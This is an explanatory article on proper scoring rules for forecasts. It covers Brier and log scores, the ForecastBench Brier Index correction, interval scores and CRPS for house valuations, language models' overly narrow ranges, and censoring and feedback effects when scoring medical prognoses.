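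Gambling provides a stronger argument. Suppose someone repeatedly splits their whole bankroll between Yes and No in proportion to their probabilities. Each result multiplies their wealth by the probability they gave it times the odds on it. The logarithm of their wealth therefore changes by their log score plus an amount that depends only on the odds. If they ever bet nothing on the winning side, they lose all their money and can't recover, just as an average log score can't recover from one infinite penalty.

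Whether such a penalty is fair depends on what caused it. A forecaster who declares an event impossible and then sees it happen has made a serious mistake. But an AI system might output 0 because of a rounding rule. Wrong records also damage log scores the most, as described earlier.

Evaluators often limit the log loss by *clipping*, which means replacing extreme probabilities with less extreme ones. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) raise reports below 0.001 to 0.001 and lower reports above 0.999 to 0.999, which caps the loss at about 6.9. They acknowledge that clipping also softens the penalty for overconfidence. Reports of 0.001 and one in a billion now get the same score, so the clipped rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper.

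A small change in the code can make the log score improper. Suppose the evaluator applies a floor of 0.001 only to the probability assigned to the actual outcome, without otherwise changing the report. Someone who says 100% gets a perfect score if the event happens and a loss of only 6.9 if it doesn't, so anyone more than about 99.7% sure gets a better expected score by claiming certainty. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a log score with a probability floor is not exactly proper. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no floor.

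The choice of score can change a ranking, though it is hard to say how often. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who answered the same 21 questions about world events. The correlation between the Brier ranking and the log ranking was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One forecaster ranked third by the Brier score but last by the log score, because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. Another ranked fourth by the Brier score and first by the log score.

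With 21 questions, one or two confident forecasts that turn out wrong can decide a ranking by log score. Turtel and colleagues scored six versions of one language model on 965 questions, with five forecasts per question. The Brier and log scores ranked the six in the same order, except that the top two swapped places. Each of those two did best on the score used as its training reward.

Other comparisons suggest that the difference is usually modest. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) compared how these three rules rank forecasters. According to Merkle and Steyvers's summary, the rankings were highly correlated, though some individuals moved many places, mostly when questions had more than two answers. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) looked at forecasts that assign a small probability to each of thousands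 of bins. With 5,000 bins, the Brier and log scores were nearly equally likely to yield a preference between two forecasts.

Lopsided weights can matter more than the choice between Brier and log. Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 people with the crowd's average forecast. By the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them (83%), and the share was similar for other rules with α = β, including the log score. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which emphasises low probabilities, the average beat only 333 (53%). The crowd was good at predicting that nothing would change, but this rule penalised it heavily when something did change.

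For elections, court rulings and similar questions, the Brier score is the safer default because a few bad records or formatting errors can't dominate it. The log score is better when the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would change a decision and the outcomes are recorded reliably. Anyone who uses it should publish the clipping limits, since these determine the maximum penalty for a confident wrong prediction. In either case, the evaluator should choose the score before seeing the results. Forecasters can't expect to gain by misreporting their probabilities under a proper score, but an evaluator can still pick whichever score makes a favoured system look best.

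### Questions with several possible answers

Brier's original formula covers questions with more than two possible answers, such as which of five candidates will win an election, or whether a court will affirm, reverse or send back a case. The forecaster gives each answer a probability. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcome, counting the answer that happened as 1 and the rest as 0. It runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, it is double the usual Brier score, because the same miss counts once under Yes and once under No. Published scores use both conventions.

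The log score uses only the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose candidate A wins, and two forecasters both gave A a 50% chance. One split the rest 30–20 between B and C, and the other gave all of it to B. Both have a log loss of 0.693, but their Brier scores are 0.38 and 0.50.

Statisticians disagree about whether that difference should count. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability on or very near the truth matters when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, and note that atmospheric scientists have wanted scores that give credit for near misses. The several-answer Brier score doesn't give that credit either. If the choices are 0, 1, 2 or 3 interest-rate cuts and the truth is 2, it treats probability placed on 1 the same as probability placed on 0.

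Scores on questions with different numbers of answers are not comparable. Giving every answer the same probability produces a Brier score of 0.5 with two answers, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. *Fair Skill Brier Score* proposes an adjustment, and its abstract reports that the adjusted score measures skill more reliably when no answer is close to certain.

Ye and colleagues' results show that raw scores can mislead. On one set of questions, their best system scored 0.626, which would be very poor on the yes-or-no scale, but giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771. On another set, the system scored 0.528, and equal probabilities would have scored 0.680. The system's lower score on the second set doesn't mean that it forecast better there, because those questions were also easier to guess.

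Sometimes the forecaster must also supply the possible answers. An AI system asked who will win next year's Nobel Peace Prize might name three people with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, leaving 0.4 for everybody else. *FutureSim* (2026) proves that a Brier-type score remains strictly proper for the named answers in this set-up, even though their probabilities don't add up to 1. The proof requires each named answer to match at most one real outcome, and each outcome to match at most one named answer. If a system lists the same person under two spellings and the grading software accepts both, the guarantee no longer holds.

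### The Brier Index and its correction

In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, introduced a new way to present Brier scores. At the time, the leading human group on its leaderboard had a score of 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103. The human group were *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, asked whether that gap was large or small, and argued that squared probabilities make it hard to tell. They proposed the Brier Index:

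(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, one who always says 50% scores 50%, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 0%. The superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%. A forecaster would score 70.6% by giving a 70.6% probability to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. The score is not the percentage of predictions that were right.

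The post first said that the index was strictly proper because it always puts forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that this doesn't follow. The institute agreed, withdrew the claim and published a correction on 5 March.

Multiplying a proper score by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it proper, because the same forecast still has the best expected score. Taking a square root can make it improper, because the average of several square roots is generally not the square root of the average. With a single question, the square root undoes the squaring of the error, so the index becomes 100% minus the absolute error, which rewards overconfidence. In the running example, the expected index is 58% for the honest forecaster, 68% for one who says 0.95, and 70% for one who says 1.

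The square root does this by shrinking large penalties more than small ones. For a forecaster who says 0.95, the Brier penalty for a miss is 361 times the penalty for a hit (0.9025 against 0.0025). After the square root, it is 19 times as large (0.95 against 0.05), so the rare miss no longer outweighs the frequent hits.

ForecastBench, however, averages the Brier scores over all questions first and takes the root once, at the end. With many independent questions the average hardly varies, so there is little left for the root to distort. For independent questions that each have a 70% chance of a Yes, and a forecaster who gives the same report every time, the report with the best expected index is:

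| Number of questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.70 |

With ten questions, the honest forecaster already has a higher expected index, 54.6% against 49.7% for the one who says 0.95. Kučinskas and colleagues also consider the ten-question case and find that the best report is very close to the truth. This result depends on the questions being independent. If all ten depended on who won one election, they would behave like a single question, and the best report would again be 1. The institute replies that ForecastBench covers many subjects and time spans and scores each system on hundreds of questions.

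The leaderboard order never changed, because taking the square root of each final average preserves their order. It would have changed if the institute had calculated an index for each question and averaged those, which amounts to ranking by absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier skill score, used in weather forecasting to measure improvement over a reference forecast, is also improper in general. However, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate.

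Taking the square root also changes the shape of a trend line, which can shift the dates projected from it. When the Forecasting Research Institute extended past progress in a straight line, it projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in March 2027 by the Brier score and in May 2027 by the index. In July 2026, before either date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up.

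A forecaster's published index can change even when the forecasts don't. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reports that the superforecasters' index on prediction-market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although all the forecasts dated from July 2024. For these questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, averages the differences, and adds back the market's average score over the whole pool of questions before taking the square root. The superforecasters' average difference from the market was −0.0173 on both dates, but the market average added back rose by 37% as the pool grew harder.

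## Scoring valuations and other numerical estimates

Sale prices depend partly on luck. A house worth $400,000 might sell for $440,000 because two families bid against each other. Before blaming a valuation tool for a miss, an evaluator needs to know how much prices vary by chance.

### How close a perfect valuer could get

The same house can't be sold twice on the same day, so researchers have to infer the chance variation in its sale price from other data, such as resales. A study of New Zealand house prices by Galimberti, Cheung and Vermeulen cites a 1989 finding by Karl Case and Robert Shiller that the yearly price growth of individual houses has a standard deviation of close to 15%. Growth is calculated from two sale prices, and chance affects both. If chance explained all of the variation in growth, and its effects were independent and equally large at the two sales, each sale price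 would have a standard deviation of 15% ÷ √2, or about 10.6%.

That is an upper limit, because some houses really gain or lose value in a year, through a new kitchen or a new road. Suppose a valuer knows the exact centre of each house's spread of possible sale prices, and the spreads follow a bell curve. With a scatter of 10.6%, this valuer would still have a median error of about 7%, and 65% of the estimates would be within 10% of the sale price. With half that scatter, the median error would be 3.6%, and 94% would be within 10%. So a tool with a median error of 7% could be nearly as accurate as possible, or its error could still be halved.

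In the examples below, the house's possible sale prices follow a bell curve centred on $400,000, with a standard deviation of $40,000.

### What a single figure stands for

A valuer who thinks a property could sell for a range of prices, but may give only one figure, has to choose which. Suppose a farmhouse is going to auction and, depending on who turns up, is equally likely to sell for $200,000, $300,000, $400,000, $500,000 or $800,000. The mean is $440,000 and the median is $400,000.

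| Estimate | Square root of expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $440,000 | **$206,000** | $168,000 | 46.7% |
| $400,000 | $210,000 | **$160,000** | 40.7% |
| $300,000 | $249,000 | $180,000 | **35.5%** |

The best estimate depends on the score. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, and expected absolute error is lowest at the median. Percentage error divides the miss by the sale price, so the same miss counts for more when the price is low. An estimate of $400,000 is 100% off if the farmhouse sells for $200,000, but only 50% off if it sells for $800,000. An estimate that is too low can be at most 100% off, but there is no limit for one that is too high.

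The choice hardly matters for the ordinary $400,000 house, because the mean and the median are the same and percentage error favours an estimate only about $4,000 lower. It does matter for odd properties, young companies and anything else with a long tail of high prices.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly a mismatch can distort a comparison. Gneiting simulated the value of a volatile asset over 100,000 days and compared three forecasters. The statistician, who knows how the simulation works, predicts the true mean each day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician wins on squared error, but the pessimist wins narrowly on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and by a huge margin on percentage error. The optimist wins if the error is divided by the forecast instead of the outcome.

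The statistician gave a good estimate of the mean, but three of the four scores reward a different forecast because the asset is usually worth much less than its mean. A fourth forecaster with the same knowledge, who adjusts the forecast to suit each score, does at least as well as everyone else on all four. For percentage error, this forecaster gives a number as close to zero as possible.

*MacroLens* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) asked models to produce a company's financial statements from a description of the company. One model, Time-MQA, gave no usable figures and had an average percentage error of exactly 100%, the same as answering zero every time. The best model that did give usable figures had an error of 170%. On the benchmark's house-price task, five general-purpose language models had average errors between 155% and 199%, all worse than the 100% error from answering $0 for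 every house.

Squared error has a different weakness, because one very inaccurate estimate can outweigh all the others. When Trirat and colleagues had models forecast share prices about a year ahead, a single forecast accounted for 99.6% of GPT-5.1's total squared error.

Gneiting advises either telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored or asking for a named quantity, such as the mean or the median, and using a score that matches it. A lender adding up the value of thousands of homes needs the mean for each home, because medians don't add up to the median of the total. A seller who wants a price that the house has an even chance of selling above needs the median.

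### Scoring ranges and whole distributions

An evaluator can't detect overconfidence about a price from a single figure. Suppose two tools both value the $400,000 house correctly, and each also gives a range with a stated 90% chance of containing the sale price. One tool's range is $334,000 to $466,000, which does have a 90% chance. The other tool is overconfident, and its range of $384,000 to $416,000 has only a 31% chance of containing the price. Scoring only the midpoints would give both tools the same score, whatever the sale price.

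Scoring a tool by *coverage*, which is how often the price falls inside its range, rewards ranges that are too wide. A tool that gives every house a range of $0 to $100 million will have perfect coverage. Requiring coverage of exactly 90% doesn't help much, since a tool could give that same range to nine houses out of ten and a range one dollar wide to the tenth.

Proper scores for ranges start from quantiles. The 95% quantile is the price that the house has a 95% chance of selling below. If a tool states x as the quantile at level τ and the house sells for y, the *pinball loss* is

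τ(y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x.

Raising x by a dollar lowers the loss by τ dollars if the house sells above x and raises it by 1 − τ dollars if it sells below. These changes balance on average when the chance of selling below x is exactly τ, so the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. Suppose the house sells for $440,000. The honest tool's 95% quantile was $466,000, so its loss is 0.05 × $26,000, or $1,300. The overconfident tool's was $416,000, so its loss is 0.95 × $24,000, or $22,800.

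The *interval score* applies the same idea to both ends of a range. For a range from l to u that should miss a share α of the time, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better. With a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each dollar by which the price misses the range adds as much to the score as 20 dollars of width. At a sale price of $440,000, the honest tool scores $132,000, the width of its range. The overconfident tool scores $512,000, which is its width of $32,000 plus 20 times its miss of $24,000. The range of $0 to $100 million scores $100 million. Each score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the range.

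Some tools give a whole distribution, F(x), the chance that the house sells for x or less. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the house sold for x or less and 0 otherwise. For any one x, this is the Brier score on the question "Will the house sell for x or less?" The CRPS adds up those scores over all possible prices. It comes out in dollars, and for a tool that gives a single figure with no spread, it equals the absolute error.

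If F is a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s, the integral works out as

s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − m)/s,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. The honest tool has s = $40,000, so a sale at $440,000 gives z = 1 and a score of about $24,100. The overconfident tool has s = $10,000, which gives z = 4 and about $34,400.

| | Honest tool | Overconfident tool |
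|---|---|---|
| Interval score, sale at $405,000 | $132,000 | $32,000 |
| Interval score, sale at $440,000 | $132,000 | $512,000 |
| Expected interval score | $165,000 | $401,000 |
| CRPS, sale at $405,000 | $9,600 | $3,300 |
| CRPS, sale at $440,000 | $24,100 | $34,400 |
| Expected CRPS | $22,600 | $27,300 |

Both scores are proper, but a single sale can still favor the overconfident tool, which gets the better interval score on about 40% of sales and the better CRPS on about 34%.

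The CRPS penalizes overconfidence much less than the interval score does. On average, the overconfident tool's CRPS is 21% worse than the honest tool's, while its interval score is 143% worse. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the CRPS may seem lenient in some contexts. This leniency can also affect models trained on the CRPS. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) notes that training on the CRPS tends to produce narrower distributions than training on the log score.

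The log score also works for distributions, using the height of the curve at the actual price, but it still gives no credit for near misses. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed. One is centred on 60 with a wide spread, and the other on 80 with a narrower spread. If the count turns out to be 190, the forecast centred on 60 gets a slightly better log score, because its longer tail gave 190 a higher probability. The forecast centred on 80 does better on a score based on distance, and it would have led the hospital to prepare more beds.

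A language model can more easily give a median and several ranges than write out a whole distribution. For forecasts in this form, Bracher and colleagues recommend the *weighted interval score*. The evaluator multiplies each range's interval score by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the total by the number of ranges plus one half. With many evenly spaced ranges, the result is close to the CRPS. The score also splits into a part for width and separate penalties for guessing too high and too low, so an evaluator can see why a tool scored badly.

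### Judging valuation tools in practice

Studies of house valuation mostly score single estimates rather than ranges. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) describes root mean squared error and the 20% hit rate (the share of estimates within 20% of the price) as standard measures. Trirat and colleagues score company valuations by median percentage error. Using the median keeps a few terrible estimates from dominating the score, but those estimates could get even worse without changing it. None of these measures can show whether a tool's ranges are too narrow.

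A hit rate also counts a miss of 21% the same as a miss of 200%. With a scatter of 10.6%, the perfect valuer described above would land within 20% of the price 94% of the time, so a 20% band can barely distinguish good tools from excellent ones. Tolerance bands are also a problem for probability forecasts. American flu forecasting contests used to give credit for all the probability placed within a set distance of the outcome, and Bracher and colleagues point out that this made the score improper.

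Accuracy alone doesn't decide which tools people use. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found that statistical valuation models beat the other methods American property-tax assessors use. Yet in a 2019 survey by the assessors' international association, only 16% of offices used them. One in four cited difficulty explaining the results to taxpayers.

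Only homes that sell have a sale price to score against, which can bias any of these scores because owners can refuse low offers. Suppose the best offer for the $400,000 house follows the bell curve above, and the owner will sell only for $400,000 or more. The recorded prices of such houses would average about $432,000, so a tool that correctly predicts the average best offer would look $32,000 too low. A tool trained to match the recorded prices would score better, but it would overestimate what a bank could expect for the same house if the bank had repossessed it and had to accept the best offer, however low.

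A valuation tool may have small errors on listed homes simply because it copies the asking price. That price reflects what the seller, and often an agent who has seen the inside, thinks the house is worth, and it influences what buyers offer. But a tool that copies it is useless to an owner deciding what to ask. The evaluator can prevent this with an information cut-off, as with any other forecast, by saving each estimate before the house is listed. If the tool is meant for listed homes, the evaluator can check whether it is more accurate than the asking price.

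Some datasets contain only asking prices. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sale prices in three places and asking prices in Barcelona, and treated the two alike. The Barcelona results measure how well a model predicts asking prices rather than sale prices.

### Language models' ranges are too narrow

Geerts and colleagues gave each language model a description of a house along with ten similar or nearby houses and their prices. In King County, which includes Seattle, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 18.6%, compared with 13.8% for LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning model trained on thousands of local sales. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a market report and the ten nearest houses, its error fell to 13.9%.

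The ranges were much worse than the estimates. The researchers asked for 90% ranges, and this is how often they contained the price:

| Model | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| LightGBM, with adjusted ranges | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

In King County, GPT-4o-mini's ranges averaged $98,000 wide and LightGBM's $316,000. An evaluator who looked only at the estimates would have thought the two tools were fairly similar. In Beijing, where prices were changing fast, GPT-4o-mini's estimates were off by 41% on average, and its ranges gave almost no indication of this.

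These are 2024 models, and newer ones do better, though on different questions. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search an archive of earlier articles. No model reached 90% coverage with its 90% ranges. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was over 100,000.

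Coverage on truly uncertain quantities may be even lower than these figures, because a model could largely look up some of the answers in the archive. One sample question asks how many deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025 would be confirmed by October, and another asks for a climate-finance commitment that governments had agreed in 2024.

Qin and Andriushchenko also calculated an interval score on the logarithms of the numbers, so that questions about millions wouldn't outweigh questions about percentages. This works only for quantities above zero. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% versus 75.3%) but a clearly better score, because its ranges were better placed. When the prompt didn't tell GPT-5.4 to aim for 90% confidence, its coverage fell to 68.2%.

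Models also seem to have trouble distinguishing confidence levels. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% ranges contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. The answers to these puzzles are fixed, so unlucky outcomes can't explain the misses. The researchers suggest that a model acts as if the most extreme possible answers were missing from its view. That fits the results, but it is an assumption they did not test separately.

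Evaluators and developers can widen the ranges afterwards with *conformal prediction*. For past cases with known answers, they measure how far each answer fell outside its range, counting answers inside the range as negative distances. They then find the distance that would have covered 90% of the cases and extend both ends of every new range by that distance. With many past sales like that of the $400,000 house, the method would move each end of the overconfident tool's range out by about $50,000, turning $384,000–$416,000 into $334,000–$466,000. Epstein and colleagues found that the method brought coverage close to the stated level for all the models they plotted. For 99% ranges, it also cut the average interval score from 293 to 119, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

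The method's guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same pool as the old ones. House prices drift, and LightGBM's coverage in Beijing fell short at 85.1% even though Geerts and colleagues used a version of the method designed to handle drift. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. The simple version adds the same dollar amount to every range, so a tool could reach 90% overall with ranges too wide for ordinary suburban houses and too narrow for farmhouses.

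## Scoring medical prognoses and legal predictions

Medical prognoses and legal predictions often can't be scored because the outcome they forecast is never observed. Patients drop out of studies, treatment can change what happens to the people a tool flags, and most lawsuits settle before a judge rules. The remaining outcomes are a skewed sample, so even a proper scoring rule can favour the wrong forecast.

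### Patients who leave early

Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether patients will survive the next twelve months, and two of five patients move away during the year. Statisticians call those two cases *censored*, meaning the hospital knows only that the patients lived at least until follow-up ended.

| Patient | Record | Predicted chance of surviving the year | Squared error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
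| Ann | Died in month 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Ben | Moved away in month 4 | 0.6 | Unknown | 0 |
| Cara | Died in month 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4/3 |
| Dev | Moved away in month 9 | 0.7 | Unknown | 0 |
| Eve | Alive after month 12 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 8/3 |

Counting the two who left as survivors gives an average Brier score of 0.126, and counting them as dead gives 0.246. Leaving them out gives 0.127, but that is also biased, because the known outcomes tend to include too high a share of deaths. Someone who dies in month 2 has had little time to move away, whereas a survivor's outcome is known only if they stay all year.

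The standard correction is *inverse probability of censoring weighting*, in which the patients who stayed represent those who left. Four patients, including Ben, were still in the study when Ben left, so the estimated chance of staying past month 4 is 3/4. Two, including Dev, remained when Dev left, which halves the chance to 3/8. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which normally estimates survival, applied to departures instead of deaths. Each known outcome gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance of staying long enough for that outcome to be observed. Multiplying the squared errors by these weights, adding them up and dividing by five, the total number of patients, gives 0.106.

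The weights add up to five. Ben's share was split equally among Cara, Dev and Eve, and Dev's enlarged share then went to Eve. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains that studies usually record early deaths, but long-lived patients are more likely to leave before they die, so the few late observations must count for more. The drawback is that Eve now carries more than half the total weight. Evaluators sometimes cap the weights, accepting a little bias so that one patient can't dominate the score.

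In *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) explain why the weighting works. If a patient has a chance S of surviving the year and a chance G of still being in the study at the end, the study records a survival with probability S × G. Dividing by G restores S. Deaths are corrected the same way, using the chance of still being in the study just before the death. For a forecast probability of survival p, the expected weighted score is then S(1 − p)² + (1 − S)p², the same as with a complete record.

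In a larger version of the running example, 1,000 patients each have a 70% chance of surviving the year, and half of the expected deaths occur in the first six months. The study stops following a random 400 of them after month 6. By then, 60 of the 400 have died, so the outcomes of the other 340 are unknown. Among the 600 patients followed for the full year, 180 die and 420 survive.

If the evaluator scores only the known outcomes, 64% of them are survivals, and a forecaster who says 0.64 beats one who correctly says 0.7. If the evaluator counts the 340 patients with unknown outcomes as survivors, the best-scoring forecast becomes 0.76, and the lead of the forecaster who says 0.7 over one who says 0.95 shrinks from 0.0625 to 0.0325. If the evaluator uses weights, the 420 survivors count as 700 and the 90 deaths after month 6 count as 150. Adding the 150 early deaths gives 700 survivors out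 of 1,000 patients, so the best-scoring forecast is 0.7 again.

### When the weights go wrong

The calculation assumed that the patients who left were like those who stayed. Suppose instead that they were sicker, and that 120 of the 340 later died rather than the 60 expected in a random group. The patients who stayed then include only 30 late deaths and 480 survivors, and weighting them up gives a survival rate of 80%. The honest forecaster's lead over the overconfident one falls to 0.0125, and a forecaster who says 0.8 scores better than both.

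If recorded facts such as age or tumour grade explain who leaves the study, the evaluator can estimate the chance of staying separately for each type of patient. Many evaluations instead use one set of weights for everybody. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) reports that weighted survival scores are generally improper when leaving depends on patients' characteristics, and describes simulations in which a wrong forecast got a better Brier score than the true probabilities.

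If the record doesn't show why patients left the study, weights based on recorded facts can't fully correct the score. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) proposes a score that directly models the link between leaving and dying. It estimates when each patient who left would have died and gives less weight to those who left early. On 12 datasets with known event times, it reduced the error in the estimated score by 12 to 16% on average compared with ordinary weighting. The gain is modest, and the analyst still has to assume the link's form and strength. In simulations, however, the new score was usually more accurate than ordinary weighting even when that assumption was wrong.

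Kvamme and Borgan found a different failure when predicting how long customers of KKBox, a music streaming service, would keep subscribing. The data ended on 29 January 2017, so for someone who joined 100 days earlier, it could include a cancellation within 200 days but not a subscription lasting that long. If the weighting model can infer the joining date, the best-scoring forecast for such a customer approaches a 100% chance of cancellation within 200 days.

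One classifier was trained after discarding customers with incomplete records, which exaggerates cancellations. As expected, it scored better at long horizons than a method designed for incomplete records. The remedy is to score a 200-day forecast only on customers who joined at least 200 days before the cut-off, including those who cancelled early. This is the same rule as waiting for every question's deadline before scoring a live forecasting test. It works only if the evaluator knows when follow-up would have ended for everyone.

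### What the concordance index measures

Many prognosis studies report the *concordance index*, or C-index, instead of scoring probabilities. It uses only pairs of patients in which one is known to have died first, and measures how often the model gave that patient the higher risk. Six of the ten pairs in the table above are usable. Ben and Cara, for example, are not a usable pair, because Ben left in month 4 and may have died before or after Cara. The model ranked all six usable pairs correctly, so its C-index is 100%.

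Halving every predicted chance of survival doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the C-index stays the same, but the weighted Brier score worsens from 0.106 to 0.213. A high C-index is therefore no evidence that a patient with a predicted 95% chance of survival actually has a 95% chance.

The C-index can also give a wrong model a higher score than a correct one when the models predict risk by a fixed date. For example, suppose every patient in two groups has a 50% chance of dying within ten years, but the deaths in group A come in the first two years and those in group B come in the last two. A correct model gives everyone a ten-year risk of 0.5, while a wrong model gives group A 0.6 and group B 0.4. If we compare one patient from each group, the patient from A dies first half the time, the patient from B dies first a quarter of the time, and otherwise both survive and the pair doesn't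 count. The wrong model therefore ranks two-thirds of the usable pairs correctly. The correct model scores only 50%, because it gives both patients the same risk and ties count as half.

*The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (Blanche, Kattan and Gerds, 2018) gives a more realistic case, in which everyone has the same risk of dying by the chosen date but the timing of death varies smoothly with a blood marker or similar measurement. A model based on the measurement had a c-index of 61.9%, while the true risks had a c-index of 50%. The paper recommends using the *area under the curve* (AUC) at that date, which compares patients who died by the date with patients who lived past it and ignores the order of the deaths. No model can beat the true risks on AUC, though it also ignores calibration.

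In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 survival analysis papers from 2023 to 2025. They judged that about 72% either did not fully match their measures to their aims or did not justify or correct for their assumptions about censoring. One paper set out to predict when leukaemia patients would have an event, but reported only the C-index. Doubling every predicted time would not have changed that index.

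### Warnings that change what happens

Complete follow-up doesn't help if the forecast changes the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 70% risk, which is correct if nobody intervenes. Doctors give fluids and steroids, and only 35 patients develop low blood pressure. The average Brier score is 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for saying 0.5 every time, and it would be worse still if the treatment had prevented more cases.

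Feedback can also make a bad forecast come true. Suppose seriously ill patients have a 70% risk of death with an aggressive treatment and a 95% risk without it. One forecaster predicts 0.7, the doctors treat, and the expected Brier score is 0.21. Another predicts 0.95, so the doctors decide that treatment would be futile and withhold it, which raises the risk to 95% and makes the expected score 0.0475. The overconfident forecaster gets a far better score, but 25 more patients per hundred die. Collecting more outcomes won't expose the mistake, because the 0.95 forecasts are now perfectly calibrated.

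Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. The model is then retrained on such cases and predicts a 0% chance for the next similar patient.

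Good discrimination after deployment doesn't rule out harm either, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves. In the paper's hypothetical example, radiotherapy for end-stage cancer raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and from 65% to 70% for slow-growing ones, and the two groups are the same size. At first everyone gets the treatment, and a model that predicts longer survival for slow-growing tumours has an AUC of 0.65. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with better predictions. Survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%, and the model's AUC rises to 0.75.

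The same researchers show that a model is useless for deciding treatment if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. If patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival still survive 40% of the time, acting on the predictions hasn't changed their outcomes. Evaluators should therefore expect a helpful tool to lose some calibration, and can't treat that loss alone as failure.

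### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

A better-defined question is what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment plan, such as no surgery for a year. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, show how to score the answers using ordinary medical records. The evaluator follows each patient only for as long as their care matches the plan. Patients who stay on the plan get extra weight if similar patients were likely to depart from it. This is the same weighting used for lost patients, except that here patients drop out of the scoring because their treatment changed, not because they moved to another city.

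Suppose that without treatment 70% of severe cases and 10% of mild cases die. A hospital has 100 of each, and treats 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. A tool without access to severity data predicts a 40% risk of death without treatment for every patient, which is correct for the group as a whole. Only 22 of the 100 untreated patients die, so the prediction looks far too high. To represent all 200 patients, each untreated severe case should count as five patients and each untreated mild case as 1.25. With those weights the death rate is 40%, as predicted.

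The method requires a record of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It also requires that some patients of every type followed the plan. If doctors treated all the severe cases, no weighting could show what would have happened to those patients without treatment. These requirements are hard to meet with hospital records, because a doctor's impression of a patient may not be written down.

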